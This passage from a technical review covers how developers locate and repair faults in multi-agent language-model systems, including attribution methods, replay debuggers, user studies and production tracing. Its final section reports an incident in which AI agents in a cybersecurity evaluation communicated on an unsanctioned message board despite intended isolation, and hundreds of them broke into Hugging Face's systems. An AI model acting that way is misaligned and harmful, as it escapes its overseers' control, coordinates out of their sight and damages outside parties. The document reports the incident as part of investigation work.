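AgentTrace starts at the step where the error appeared and collects its immediate predecessors, then their predecessors, and so on for up to ten rounds. In one of the paper's examples, a planner describes how to calculate an average, and a coder writes the program. At step 3, the coder adds a line with `=` instead of `==`. A reviewer approves the code at step 4, and the program crashes at step 5. GPT-4 identified step 5, where the error was visible, as the source, while AgentTrace correctly identified step 3.

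The backward search alone would not have found the answer, because all the earlier steps lead to the crash. When a team works in sequence, the search may not rule out any steps, but it is more useful when the work branches. If another agent had been writing documentation that no agent in the coding branch used, the search would have excluded that agent's work.

The ranking therefore has to do most of the work. AgentTrace scores each suspect on five groups of features and adds them up with fixed weights:

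| Features | Weight | Accuracy with these features alone |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the run | 0.70 | 87.3% |
| Links to other steps | 0.20 | 34.5% |
| Wording, such as "error" or "maybe" | 0.05 | 28.7% |
| Role of the agent and changes of agent | 0.03 | 15.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.02 | 12.1% |
| All together | 1.00 | 94.9% |

GPT-4 chose the right step in 68.5% of the same 550 failures, compared with 9.1% for choosing at random. It took 8.3 seconds per run, while AgentTrace took 0.12. GPT-4 is a weak baseline by current standards, because the version tested was from 2023 and the prompt told it to answer with only a step number. Almost half of GPT-4's mistakes were like the one in the coding example, where it chose the step with the visible error.

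### Where AgentTrace's faults were planted

The 550 failures are synthetic. A program generated correct runs of 8 to 15 steps from templates, changed one step and carried the resulting errors into later steps. It put 60% of the faults at steps 2 or 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6 and 10% later. The ranking's weights were chosen using 50 further scenarios, and this kind of tuning can fit a ranking to where the generator tends to put faults.

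The baselines don't rule this out. Always choosing the first step scored 3.6%, and always choosing the step before the error scored 12.7%, but the generator seldom put faults in either place. The paper does not include a baseline that always chooses the more common of steps 2 and 3, which would have been right at least 30% of the time without reading the log.

Still, a preference for early steps can't be the whole explanation, because AgentTrace found 92.7% of the faults planted at step 7 or later, compared with 96.1% of those planted at steps 2 and 3.

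It is hard to see how position alone could reach 87.3% with the printed formula. The position score is the average of four features: how late the step comes, how early it comes, how far it is from the error, and its depth in the graph. In a simple chain of steps, if depth means distance from the start, the features cancel out and every step scores 0.5. If depth means distance back from the error, the first step always scores highest, but it was almost never the faulty one.

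The generated graphs average 10.8 steps and 14.2 links, whereas a simple chain of that length would have 9.8 links. The score may reflect the pattern of the extra links, or the program may calculate it differently from the paper. If planting a fault changes the pattern of links, AgentTrace could find the fault from the shape of the graph. The generator would then have left a clue, much as missing reasoning revealed the inserted errors in Xu and Gao's tests.

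The paper argues that position matters in real systems too, because early planning decisions affect everything that follows. Many of the steps labelled in TraceElephant are early ones, which gives this some support. But a tool that strongly favours early steps would be unreliable when the fault occurs later, so a developer would need to test it on traces from their own system before trusting it. The 94.9% accuracy applies only to faults from this generator.

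### When the log does not contain the links

AgentTrace relies on an accurate log and on references to data that it can follow from step to step. Many logs contain only conversation, without these references. For such logs, CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to reconstruct the links between steps. It divides the run into subtasks and writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each. It then works backwards through the subtasks to find those that missed their goals, and narrows the search to an agent and a step.

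For each suspected step, CHIEF checks whether the input was already wrong. If it was, CHIEF traces the bad data back to where it first appeared. If the input was right and the output wrong, it attributes the fault to that step. It handles loops separately, attributing the fault to the orchestrator if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, or to the other agent if that agent keeps failing while the orchestrator tries new approaches. It ignores errors that a later step corrected.

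On Who&When, CHIEF identified the right agent in about 77% of both the short logs and the long Magentic-One logs. It found the right step in 52% of the short logs and 29% of the long ones. It did much better than Famas on every measure except finding steps in the long logs, and it needed no reruns. However, CHIEF uses worked solutions to tasks from GAIA, a set of test questions that also supplied at least some of the tasks in Who&When. If those solutions included the tested questions, the scores are too high.

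A language model that reconstructs a graph can also invent or miss links. A wrong link is worse than a vague suspicion because it directs the search to a particular step and makes the result look well supported.

Even an accurate graph contains many errors that are not the origin of the failure. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) presents traces annotated to separate harmless anomalies from errors that contributed to the failure. Of the contributing errors, 33% were root errors, 40% had been passed on from earlier steps and 27% made an existing problem worse. A developer who repaired one of these errors at random would miss a root error about two times out of three.

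### Faults that each method would miss

The three approaches need different evidence, so they fail in different situations. The examples below use the team that converts European and Japanese sales into dollars.

| Method | What it needs | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based diagnosis | A specification that wrong behaviour would contradict | C reports last year's sales from a genuine source, and no rule specifies the year |
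| Spectrum analysis | Many runs of the same task, with some failures and some successes | B's exchange rates are out of date in every run, so every run fails |
| Dependency tracing | A complete record of which steps used which results | A overwrites a shared file that B reads, and the log doesn't record either event |

One method may find a fault that another misses. If C chooses the wrong year in only some runs, spectrum analysis could find the fault without a rule about years. A rule that exchange rates must be less than a day old would expose B's fault in a single run. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* combines two of the approaches by looking for patterns of failure across many runs and then tracing dependencies within a few typical ones.

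A developer might want more than one method to debug a system like the Chicago team. Every run would lack the weather observations, so counting actions would not reveal the problem. The rule about recorded observations would flag the answer, and the developer could then trace its dependencies back to the step that extracted the empty text.

### From a suspect to a cause

A high suspiciousness score shows correlation, not necessarily causation. Repeating the same task removes one common source of misleading correlations, differences in question difficulty, but others remain. Suppose a website is often down, which makes agents retry their searches and can cause runs to fail. Retries might occur in 8 of 10 failed runs and 2 of 10 successful ones, which gives them a score of 0.80, but forbidding retries would not fix the outages.

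A path in a dependency graph shows that information could have travelled from one step to another, but not that it made a difference. For example, if A sent B a message about the layout of the report, the graph would link them even if B would have converted the figures in the same way without it. CHIEF calls its last stage "counterfactual attribution", but this stage analyses the recorded run and does not rerun the team with anything changed.

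Model-based diagnosis supports a stronger claim. If the model and the observations are right, at least one agent in each conflict must be faulty. But breaking a rule may be harmless if the rule covers more than the outcome. For example, an agent that omits the citation for a correct figure breaks a rule without causing the report to fail.

To show that a suspected step caused the failure, the developer has to correct it in several replays and compare the results with those of unchanged replays. If the agents succeed in 17 of 20 corrected runs and 8 of 20 unchanged ones, that is good evidence that the step matters. Testing all 130 steps of a long log this way would take 5,200 runs, while testing the three highest-ranked suspects would take 120. Even an imperfect ranking can therefore save a lot of work if it puts the real cause near the top.

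## Do explanations help people and automated debuggers repair agents?

A ranking that puts the real cause near the top is useful only if someone then repairs the team. Few studies of explanation tools measure repair. Most measure whether people liked an explanation, could predict an agent's behaviour, or found the fault. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. A developer may like an explanation that is wrong, or correctly predict that a robot will stop at a doorway without knowing why. Even a developer who knows which agent is faulty may not know how to change it.

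Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding measure people's opinions but not whether an explanation serves its purpose. They recommend measuring what people can do with the explanation. In most of their tests for debugging, people predict something, such as the agent's next action, its overall goal, or what change in the situation would make it act differently. Boggess and colleagues asked their participants such questions, and in the evaluation of AXIS a language model made the predictions. These tests are easy to score, but someone who can predict faulty behaviour perfectly may still not know how to stop it.

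### Searching for a planted fault in a driving agent

*ASQ-IT* describes a study in which people looked for a planted fault in a trained agent that drove a car on a simulated highway. The paper's tool searches recordings of the agent for video clips that match a user's description. The user specifies how a scene starts and ends, and something that should change or stay constant in between. For example, a user might ask for scenes that begin with the car in lane 2 behind another car and end with it in lane 1. The study tested only this one agent, which didn't control the other cars, so it provides no direct evidence about faults in a team.

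The thirteen participants had each taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five watched up to forty clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had chosen as the agent's most important moments, and could only move to the next or previous clip.

In the first task, the car drove normally until a trigger event, after which it preferred the top lane. Participants had to pick the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users identified it, six of them as soon as they queried it. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and based their answers mostly on the triggers they had seen most often.

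In the second task, the car began trying to hit other cars after a different trigger. The researchers showed all participants two clips of the change, told them what the fault was and asked them to guess the trigger. They then used their tool to test the guess. A completely wrong answer scored 0 points and the exact trigger scored 3.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Revised their first hypothesis | 6 | 1 |
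| Scored higher after revising | 4 | 0 |
| Scored lower after revising | 0 | 1 |
| Had the exact trigger but rejected it for a partial answer | Not reported | 3 |

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified, verified and submitted the exact trigger. At most two of the five HIGHLIGHTS users could have submitted it, since three had rejected it. The difference between 50% and at most 40% is not convincing with so few people.

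Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that the HIGHLIGHTS users formed more correct first hypotheses, and that ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only after repeated checking. According to the 2023 account of the study, both groups made their first guesses after watching the same two clips. The difference may therefore be due to chance or to what they had learned in the first task, and doesn't necessarily mean that fixed summaries are better for forming hypotheses. Either way, the ASQ-IT users had more room to improve. The study provides some evidence that queries help people test a hypothesis, but none that queries help them form one.

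The test also suited the tool, because users could express the possible triggers with ASQ-IT's menus. They could not have queried a trigger that the menus left out, such as the unlisted battery level in the rescue example. In a separate study, 40 people without a background in AI matched queries to videos and descriptions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. This shows that people can learn the interface, but neither study asked anyone to repair the car.

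### Tools for people who debug language-model teams

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company, including seven developers and two domain experts who knew little about AI. One said that it could take ten minutes to find out whether a fix had worked. Another had noticed that agents carry on with a task even after everything has gone wrong. Based on these interviews, the researchers built XAgen, a tool with three functions:

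- It turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and activates each part as the run reaches it.
- It lets users comment on an agent's output and change the agents' settings before the next run.
- It has a language model judge each task's output against the task's goal and the user's comments.

Eight people from the same organisation used XAgen on one task and raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, on another. One team of agents had to improve a badly designed web page, and the other had to write a literature review with a summary table. The researchers had deliberately misconfigured both teams, so the web page could lose its styling and the table might list only authors, years and links. Participants had 20 minutes per session to improve the settings.

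On average, participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most. They found the comments least useful, partly because they had too little time for several rounds of changes. Some copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' prompts.

All these results measure what participants liked. Wang and colleagues conclude that XAgen helped users locate failures and improve the settings, but they base this on what participants said. In a later study, they plan to measure how long people take to identify errors and how accurately they correct them. When participants copied the judge's reasons into a prompt, they showed that they found the reasons plausible. This is weak evidence that the reasons were correct, because judges often blame the wrong step.

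A study of eight people is good for finding problems with an interface. In this one, participants wanted more visual outputs instead of dense text. A study this small can also detect a strong preference, because eight people with no real preference would all choose the same tool in only 1 of 128 studies. It gives a much less precise estimate of success rates. If seven of the eight had repaired their team, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%.

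In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) also measured whether people could get a failed run to succeed. Their tool, AGDebugger, saves the agents' state before every message, so a user can return to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the team continue from there. The saved state is approximate. For the web-browsing agent, it includes the page's address and scroll position, but not everything in the browser. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

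In the first part of the study, six people examined two failed runs by Magentic-One, with 71 and 90 messages. Each person used the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the overview chart for the other. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before their first edit.

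In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors the first group had found and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the correct answer. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but only two of them succeeded, so people can like a tool without managing to repair a run with it. The low success rate doesn't show that the tool was useless, because Magentic-One consistently failed these tasks and nobody attempted them without the tool for comparison.

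The eight participants made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Both successful participants edited an early message. One suggested writing code instead of searching the web for a baseball statistic, and the other told the web-browsing agent to sort a table before reading it. Other participants asked that agent to visit three websites at once, although it can only do one thing per instruction. A developer needs to know about such limits to write an edit that works, but an explanation of the failed run may not include them.

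No participant changed an agent's prompt or settings, apparently for fear of breaking something. Even the successful edits therefore fixed only the run in which they were made. The next time someone asks a similar question, the web-browsing agent may again read the table without sorting it.

*AgentStepper* (2026) reports a test with a real bug in the program rather than a bad message. In RepairAgent, a software development agent, a tool call returned a success message although the change had not been applied to the code. Three of the five people who used the AgentStepper debugger found the bug, compared with one person in the control group. The debugger displays every intermediate change to the code, so its users could see that nothing had changed. This plausibly explains the better result, but the groups were tiny, and people who knew more about language-model agents generally understood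 the runs better.

The user study in *DiLLS* also covered only diagnosis. Participants suggested improvements to the agent team but didn't try them, and the researchers had no established correct diagnoses to compare their answers with.

### Turning a suspicion into an edit

An automated debugger can test an explanation without anyone having to find it convincing. *DoVer* does this for language-model teams in the following steps:

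1. A language model divides the failed run into trials. A new trial starts whenever the team makes a new plan or substantially changes the old one.
2. For each trial, the language model names a suspected agent and step and explains what went wrong.
3. It turns the explanation into an edit, which either rewrites an instruction from the orchestrator or changes the plan.
4. The program restores the team to the suspected step, makes the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times.
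5. A second language model checks whether the team followed the edit and whether it made more progress than before.

In one failed run, Magentic-One had to start from a NASA picture of the day and identify the architects of a building in Chicago. Its web-browsing agent scrolled aimlessly through the picture archive. DoVer made an edit instructing the agent to search the archive for the first week of August 2015 and look for city lights or a horizon. Magentic-One then found the picture and reached the right answer.

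DoVer counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts the suspicion as refuted if the team follows the edit in at least two reruns but makes little progress, and as partly confirmed if the team makes substantial progress without succeeding. It counts everything else as inconclusive. The first three rows below are for Magentic-One, and the last is for a team that solves mathematics problems with AG2.

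| Tasks | Failed runs | Edits tested | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks (easiest level) | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

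The paper describes these results as 18%, 28% and 49% of failures recovered. However, the percentages are shares of reruns, with three reruns per edit and often several edits per task. We can't work out from them what share of the failed tasks had a reliable repair.

The conditions were also favourable, because the prompts for the diagnoses and edits included the correct answer to the task. The language model had instructions not to reveal the answer in the edit, but it could still use the answer to decide where the team had gone wrong. As with judges that read logs, the correct answer is often unavailable after a failure in real use.

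More than half of DoVer's edits on the Who&When tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry them out. After one edit, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. DoVer can edit the orchestrator's messages but can't give an agent a new tool.

DoVer's developers read through the inconclusive GAIA runs and found two recurring faults: the web-browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page, and it couldn't process PDF files. After they fixed both, DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive tasks. These fixes are more useful than most of the successful edits because they changed the agent itself and could help with any future task that involves a long page or a PDF. However, people still had to find the faults, and the three tasks came from the same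 set they had searched to find them.

DoVer requires a way to save and restore the state of the whole agent team. Adding this to AG2 took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

### Why edited reruns need unedited ones for comparison

It is unclear how many of these successes were due to the edits, because the DoVer paper does not report rerunning the teams without the edits. Luan and colleagues found that many successful runs failed when repeated unchanged. Some failed runs will likewise succeed when repeated unchanged, so a test that starts only with failures will tend to show an improvement even if the edits do nothing.

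The mathematics result is especially hard to interpret for this reason. The team had solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems on its first attempt, so some of its 214 failures may have been bad luck. Without knowing how often an unedited second attempt would succeed, we can't tell whether 49% is a good result.

Three reruns per edit reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. The table shows how often DoVer's rule would confirm the suspicion behind an edit that doesn't change the team's chance of success. The last column is for a run with four such edits, about the average number for the GAIA tasks in Who&When.

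| Success rate of an unedited rerun | One useless edit confirmed | At least one of four confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 22% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |

A developer who tries several edits and keeps the one that works could therefore easily keep a useless one.

The paper also tests two methods that criticise the team's final answer and then try to improve it. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. However, these methods don't send the team back to an earlier step, so the results don't show what would happen if the team simply got another chance from there.

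In the other comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4o, which normally writes the edits, with the smaller open model Qwen3-8B. The share of successful reruns fell from 17.6% to 11.3%. If the edits had no effect, the choice of model shouldn't matter, so the drop suggests that they help. The evidence is weak because the difference is small and the two models produced different numbers of edits.

A proper comparison would restore the team to the same step and let it continue without the edit. Restarting the whole task isn't equivalent, because a team restored to step 40 keeps the mistakes and useful findings from the first 39 steps. To reliably detect an improvement from 20% to 50% for one edit, a developer would need about 40 edited reruns and 40 unedited ones. Estimating the average benefit of many edits takes fewer reruns per edit. Adding three unedited reruns for each of DoVer's edits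 would only have doubled the number of reruns, and would have shown how much the edits helped on average.

Participants in the AGDebugger study faced the same difficulty, and several couldn't tell whether an edit had made any difference. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating an edit several times to see whether the result is consistent. This helps, but consistent success could still mean that the team usually succeeds from that point without the edit.

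### When different edits repair the same run

DoVer reports that several different edits can each repair the same failed task. We would expect this in failures like the first sales report, where correcting either the researcher or the checker would have prevented the error.

This finding also makes it less surprising that people disagree about the responsible step. When the researchers re-examined 29 Who&When failures, they considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had tried several strategies, each of which could fail for its own reason. Five involved a problem between agents, such as an orchestrator that told the web-browsing agent to click on a button that didn't exist, after which the agent clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some failures had more than one of these problems.)

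A confirmed suspicion can therefore still be a poor explanation. A changed plan may succeed because it avoids the faulty agent, even if the language model blamed a different one. DoVer could also reject a correct suspicion. In the sales report with two wrong figures, it would test the correction to researcher A's figure alone. The other figure would still be wrong, so DoVer could count the suspicion against A as refuted.

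If several edits work, the developer should prefer the one that will prevent the most failures. The instruction to search a picture archive for the first week of August 2015 is useless for any other question, while a checker that opens every source could catch errors by many agents. To find out whether a change helps in general, the developer has to make it permanent and run the team on new tasks. These should include some that the team could already do, because a change that helps one agent can cause another to fail.

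### Scoring an explanation by the repaired agent

The studies so far measure different outcomes, and their comparison groups differ as well:

| Study | What it measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT, fault study | Liking; locating a fault | Fixed video summaries |
| XAgen | Liking | Raw logs and AgentOps |
| AGDebugger, first part | Liking; describing errors | The tool without resets or the overview chart |
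| AGDebugger, second part | Liking; repairing a run | Nothing |
| AgentStepper, RepairAgent task | Locating a fault | A control group |
| DoVer | Repairing a run; testing suspected faults | Two methods that revise the final answer |

None of them compares how well an agent performs after a repair made with an explanation and after a repair made without one. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL to do this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They would deliberately break an agent, give a language model that writes code (the "coder") one explanation method, and ask it to repair the agent. The coder could read the source code, run experiments, use the explanation method as often as its budget allowed and retrain the agent. A separate program would then measure the repaired agent's performance *P* and calculate

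score = (P<sub>repaired</sub> − P<sub>broken</sub>) / (P<sub>clean</sub> − P<sub>broken</sub>)

The main score measures how much of the gap between the broken agent and the clean agent, a version without the fault, is closed by the coder's repair. If the broken agent earns 20 points per game, the clean agent earns 100, and the repair raises the broken agent to 80, the score is (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1.

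This score partly reflects the coder's own skill, so the benchmark includes a baseline in which the coder tries to repair the same agent without any explanation method. If the coder gets the agent to 60 points that way, the baseline score is 0.5, and the explanation method has added 0.25. In another comparison, the coder receives a plain description of the fault. If it still can't repair the agent fully, the remaining difficulty is in carrying out the repair.

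One of the proposed test environments is a small grid with treasures and pits. The agent should walk past small treasures to reach a large one, but a fault in training can make it give too little weight to distant rewards. Another is a data centre in which a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. Rachum and colleagues plan to repeat each combination of fault and method at least six times. They report no results for EvalXRL yet and describe a pilot as the next step.

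This design is good for testing whether explanations lead to repairs, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation and the baseline shows what the explanation adds. However, some of the faults may be too easy to find in the source code. For example, the treasure-hunting agent has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.99, and a good coder might notice this without any explanation. The baseline score would then be close to 1, and no method could add much. The faults that involve no error in the code, such as a cooling system that learned in summer and has to work in winter, would be a better test.

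Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, who might find a chart easier to use than structured text. The result could also depend on how well a method is documented, so they suggest testing each method with both short and detailed documentation.

EvalXRL is designed for single agents. The same formula would work with a team's reward, but it could hide an unrepaired fault. In the doorway example, a coder could retrain one of the two cautious robots to always go first. The pair would then get through and score well, but the unchanged robot would still get stuck with any other cautious partner. A version for teams would need to test the repaired agents with partners that weren't part of the repair.

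### Explanations that make repair harder

Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one combination of fault and method, the coder will do worse with the explanation than without it. They expect this when the explanation describes something true that didn't cause the problem. For example, an explanation might correctly state that the data-centre agent runs the cooling too hard, when the real fault is in the sensor. A coder who responded by penalising energy use could make the agent worse. The researchers plan to detect such harm with scores that can fall below 0. If the broken agent in the earlier example fell from 20 points to 12, the score would be −0.1.

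Rachum and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a language model predicted another model's behaviour no better with any explanation method than with no explanation. They also cite a study of automated program repair in which adding full execution traces helped in only two of six set-ups. These results show that more information often fails to help, but they don't show that it does harm. The clips may have misled the three HIGHLIGHTS users who rejected the right trigger, but we can't tell without a comparison group that saw no clips.

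Whether explanations help on average depends on how often they are right and how much the wrong ones hinder repair. As an invented example, suppose a developer can repair 40% of faults in a day without help, 80% with a correct explanation, and 10% with a wrong one, because they spend most of the day on the wrong agent. Explanations then help only if more than 43% of them are correct. If half are correct, the repair rate rises to 45%, and if a third are, it falls to 33%. Recent judges' accuracy at finding the faulty step is in roughly this range, so the same judge could help with short logs and do harm with long ones.

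A quick test can limit the damage from a wrong explanation. In one of DoVer's runs, the language model's explanation was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. DoVer then instructed the agent to open the file. The agent did so, but all three reruns still failed, so DoVer rejected the explanation. A developer who believed it might have spent the day rewriting the agent's file search.

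## How are explanations used after deployment?

After deployment, a fault can recur in many runs before anyone notices it, and the developer has to repair it while people depend on the system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides this work into capturing and storing traces, attributing each failure to a component or step, and turning that diagnosis into a fix. The fix can correct the run in progress or stop the agents from repeating the mistake.

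### From an alert to a tested change

Suppose a company's agents write 400 sales reports a week. A researcher finds the figures, a converter converts them to dollars, a writer drafts the report and a checker approves it. A simple program then compares the year of each source with the year the customer asked about. It usually flags almost no reports, but one week in January it flags 14.

The developer retrieves the traces of these 14 runs and of some unflagged runs from the same week. In every flagged run, the customer wanted figures for the year that had just ended. The companies had not published them yet, so the researcher supplied figures from the year before. Its prompt requires a figure for every request. The unflagged runs used the same prompt, but the figures they needed were available.

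The developer could prevent this by changing the researcher's prompt to tell it to answer "not available" when there is no figure, by making the search tool return only pages about the requested year, or by giving the checker a rule to reject figures from the wrong year. The developer changes the prompt, because the rule would stop bad reports without producing good ones, and a change to the tool would affect every other agent that uses it.

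Before releasing the changed team of agents, the developer runs it several times on the 14 failed tasks and on a sample of tasks that the team used to get right. The developer also has to rerun the old version on the same tasks for comparison. Many companies have no such test set. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of the 20 teams of developers interviewed had no test set with expected answers. Four of the other five built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets, so saved traces can also supply tests for later repairs.

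### A repair that breaks another agent

The converter relied on the researcher always returning a number. When the researcher now correctly answers "not available", the converter treats the missing number as zero, and the report shows no European sales for the company.

Testing the researcher alone would not reveal this. The tasks that the team used to get right would not reveal it either, because all the figures for those tasks are available. The developer would find it in the 14 failed tasks only by reading the finished reports, since the program that raised the alert finds no source from the wrong year and so flags nothing. A dependency graph like AgentTrace's would show in advance that the converter uses the researcher's output.

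The developer could also test the converter directly. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that wraps around an existing team, records its model and tool calls, and can insert faults at the same points. Replacing one figure with "not available" would show how the later agents respond. The paper reports only an initial validation, on a demonstration workflow and one existing team.

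Once the converter can pass on "not available" unchanged, the developer releases both changes together. A short period without failures is weak evidence that the changes worked. If reports kept failing at the 3.5% rate seen in the week of the alert, there would still be about a 17% chance that none of the next 50 failed. That chance drops below 5% at 85 reports. The failures may also stop by themselves in spring, when most companies have published their results.

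The developer can deal with both problems by running the old version in the background on the same requests, without sending out its reports. This shows what the new version does with the requests on which the old one fails. Counting how often the researcher answers "not available" is also useful, in case it now gives up on figures it could find.

### What must be in the record

The developer could make this diagnosis because the traces contained the researcher's prompt and search results. If the system doesn't save such details during the run, developers often can't recover them later.

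| What to record | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the failures began when the model changed |
| Versions of prompts, tools, rules and permissions | Which instructions the researcher had that day |
| The full input to each agent | Whether the writer ever received the right figure |
| Tool calls and results, including a copy of each page | Whether the source was wrong or the researcher misread it |
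| The sender and recipients of each message | Whether a figure came from the researcher or the customer |
| The time of each action | Whether an agent read a file before or after another agent changed it |
| Memory and shared files at the start | Whether a mistake carried over from an earlier run |
| The reason the run ended, and any human changes | Whether the team finished, reached a limit or was interrupted |

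Inputs deserve particular attention, since they clearly helped the judges in the TraceElephant tests to find the faulty step.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record called a Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan, the tools' inputs and outputs, information about policies and fairness, and hashes of the evidence, which are short codes calculated from files that no longer match if someone alters the files. The packet could make audits easier, but the paper leaves testing it to future work. Developers would still need the full trace for debugging, because a summary may omit an important detail.

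### Storage and privacy

Full inputs take far more space than the messages alone, because each call to a language model usually includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose each step of a 100-step run adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the inputs add up to about 5 million. At four bytes per token, the inputs for 10,000 such runs would take about 200 gigabytes. Storing each message once, along with a list of the messages in each call, would reduce this to about 4 gigabytes. Screenshots and copies of web pages would add more.

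Developers need records of successful runs to compare with failed ones, and some failures are discovered late. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed builds agents for insurance approvals, where the first sign of a mistake may be a financial loss or a delay for a patient. To save space, a reasonable compromise would be to keep every run for a few months, then keep only the flagged runs and a small sample of the rest.

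Privacy is a harder problem. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed systems retrieved confidential data, which can end up in the traces. Raza and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data and requires them to delete it in some cases. Removing names before storage reduces the risk but can hide the fault. If an agent confuses two customers and the log shows both as "[name]", nobody can see the mistake. Replacing each name with its own code keeps the customers distinct, although other details in the trace may still identify them.

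### Why an exact rerun may be impossible

Pan and colleagues examined 20 systems in interviews, and 17 of them used closed models, which developers usually reach through another company's servers. The provider can change or withdraw such a model, and may also change filters or instructions that the developer never sees. Even an unchanged model can answer differently, as Luan and colleagues found when they repeated successful runs. The web pages and databases that the agents used may have changed too.

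Replaying the recorded results up to a chosen step avoids some of these differences, but every later step still depends on the current model. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the developer can only test its successor. That test can show whether the system still has the fault, which may be enough for maintenance, but not what caused the original failure, which an incident investigator needs to know.

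Model changes cause new faults. Pan and colleagues report that developers fit prompts and tests to a particular model's behaviour, so an upgrade can break the workflow. Some teams therefore run old models alongside new ones, which also makes reruns easier as long as the provider keeps the old models available.

### How practitioners keep deployed agents working

Pan and colleagues collected their evidence between April and November 2025. Besides the interviews, they surveyed 306 practitioners and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 of these systems had answers on evaluation. People checked the outputs in 74% of those 31, and language-model judges did so in 52%. Because the sample is so small, the 74% figure is less precise than it looks.

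Every interviewed team that used a judge combined it with human review. In some teams, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Practitioners also make faults easier to find by limiting what agents can do. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a largely fixed sequence of tasks. Some agents can only read production systems or write reports about them. With so few steps between human checks, developers may have much less need for a tool that searches a 130-step log.

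Tools built for a particular framework may not fit some deployed systems. Pan and colleagues found that 17 of the interviewed teams had written their own software for running agents, and two had moved away from frameworks such as CrewAI. In the wider survey, however, 61% of systems used a framework.

This is better evidence than vendors' claims, but it is indirect. The study covers how developers build and evaluate agents, not how accurately they diagnose failures, and it doesn't treat multi-agent systems separately. Companies also chose whether to take part, and those with successful systems may have been more willing. The finding that runs are short applies to 2025, and developers may let newer models work longer without a check.

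*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses bugs that people discussed on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face forums. These discussions show what developers ask for help with, but they leave out faults that companies fix privately or never notice.

### Investigating 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned about the attack in six days at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the researchers found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an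 unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The investigators had two main sets of records. One contained 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, which they reduced to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request any further data.

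The investigators tested how complete the records were by picking messages at random and trying to trace them to the agents that wrote them. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts and could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that these transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, in which the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and another six to an agent. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use this test to look for gaps that they would not notice by reading the available transcripts.

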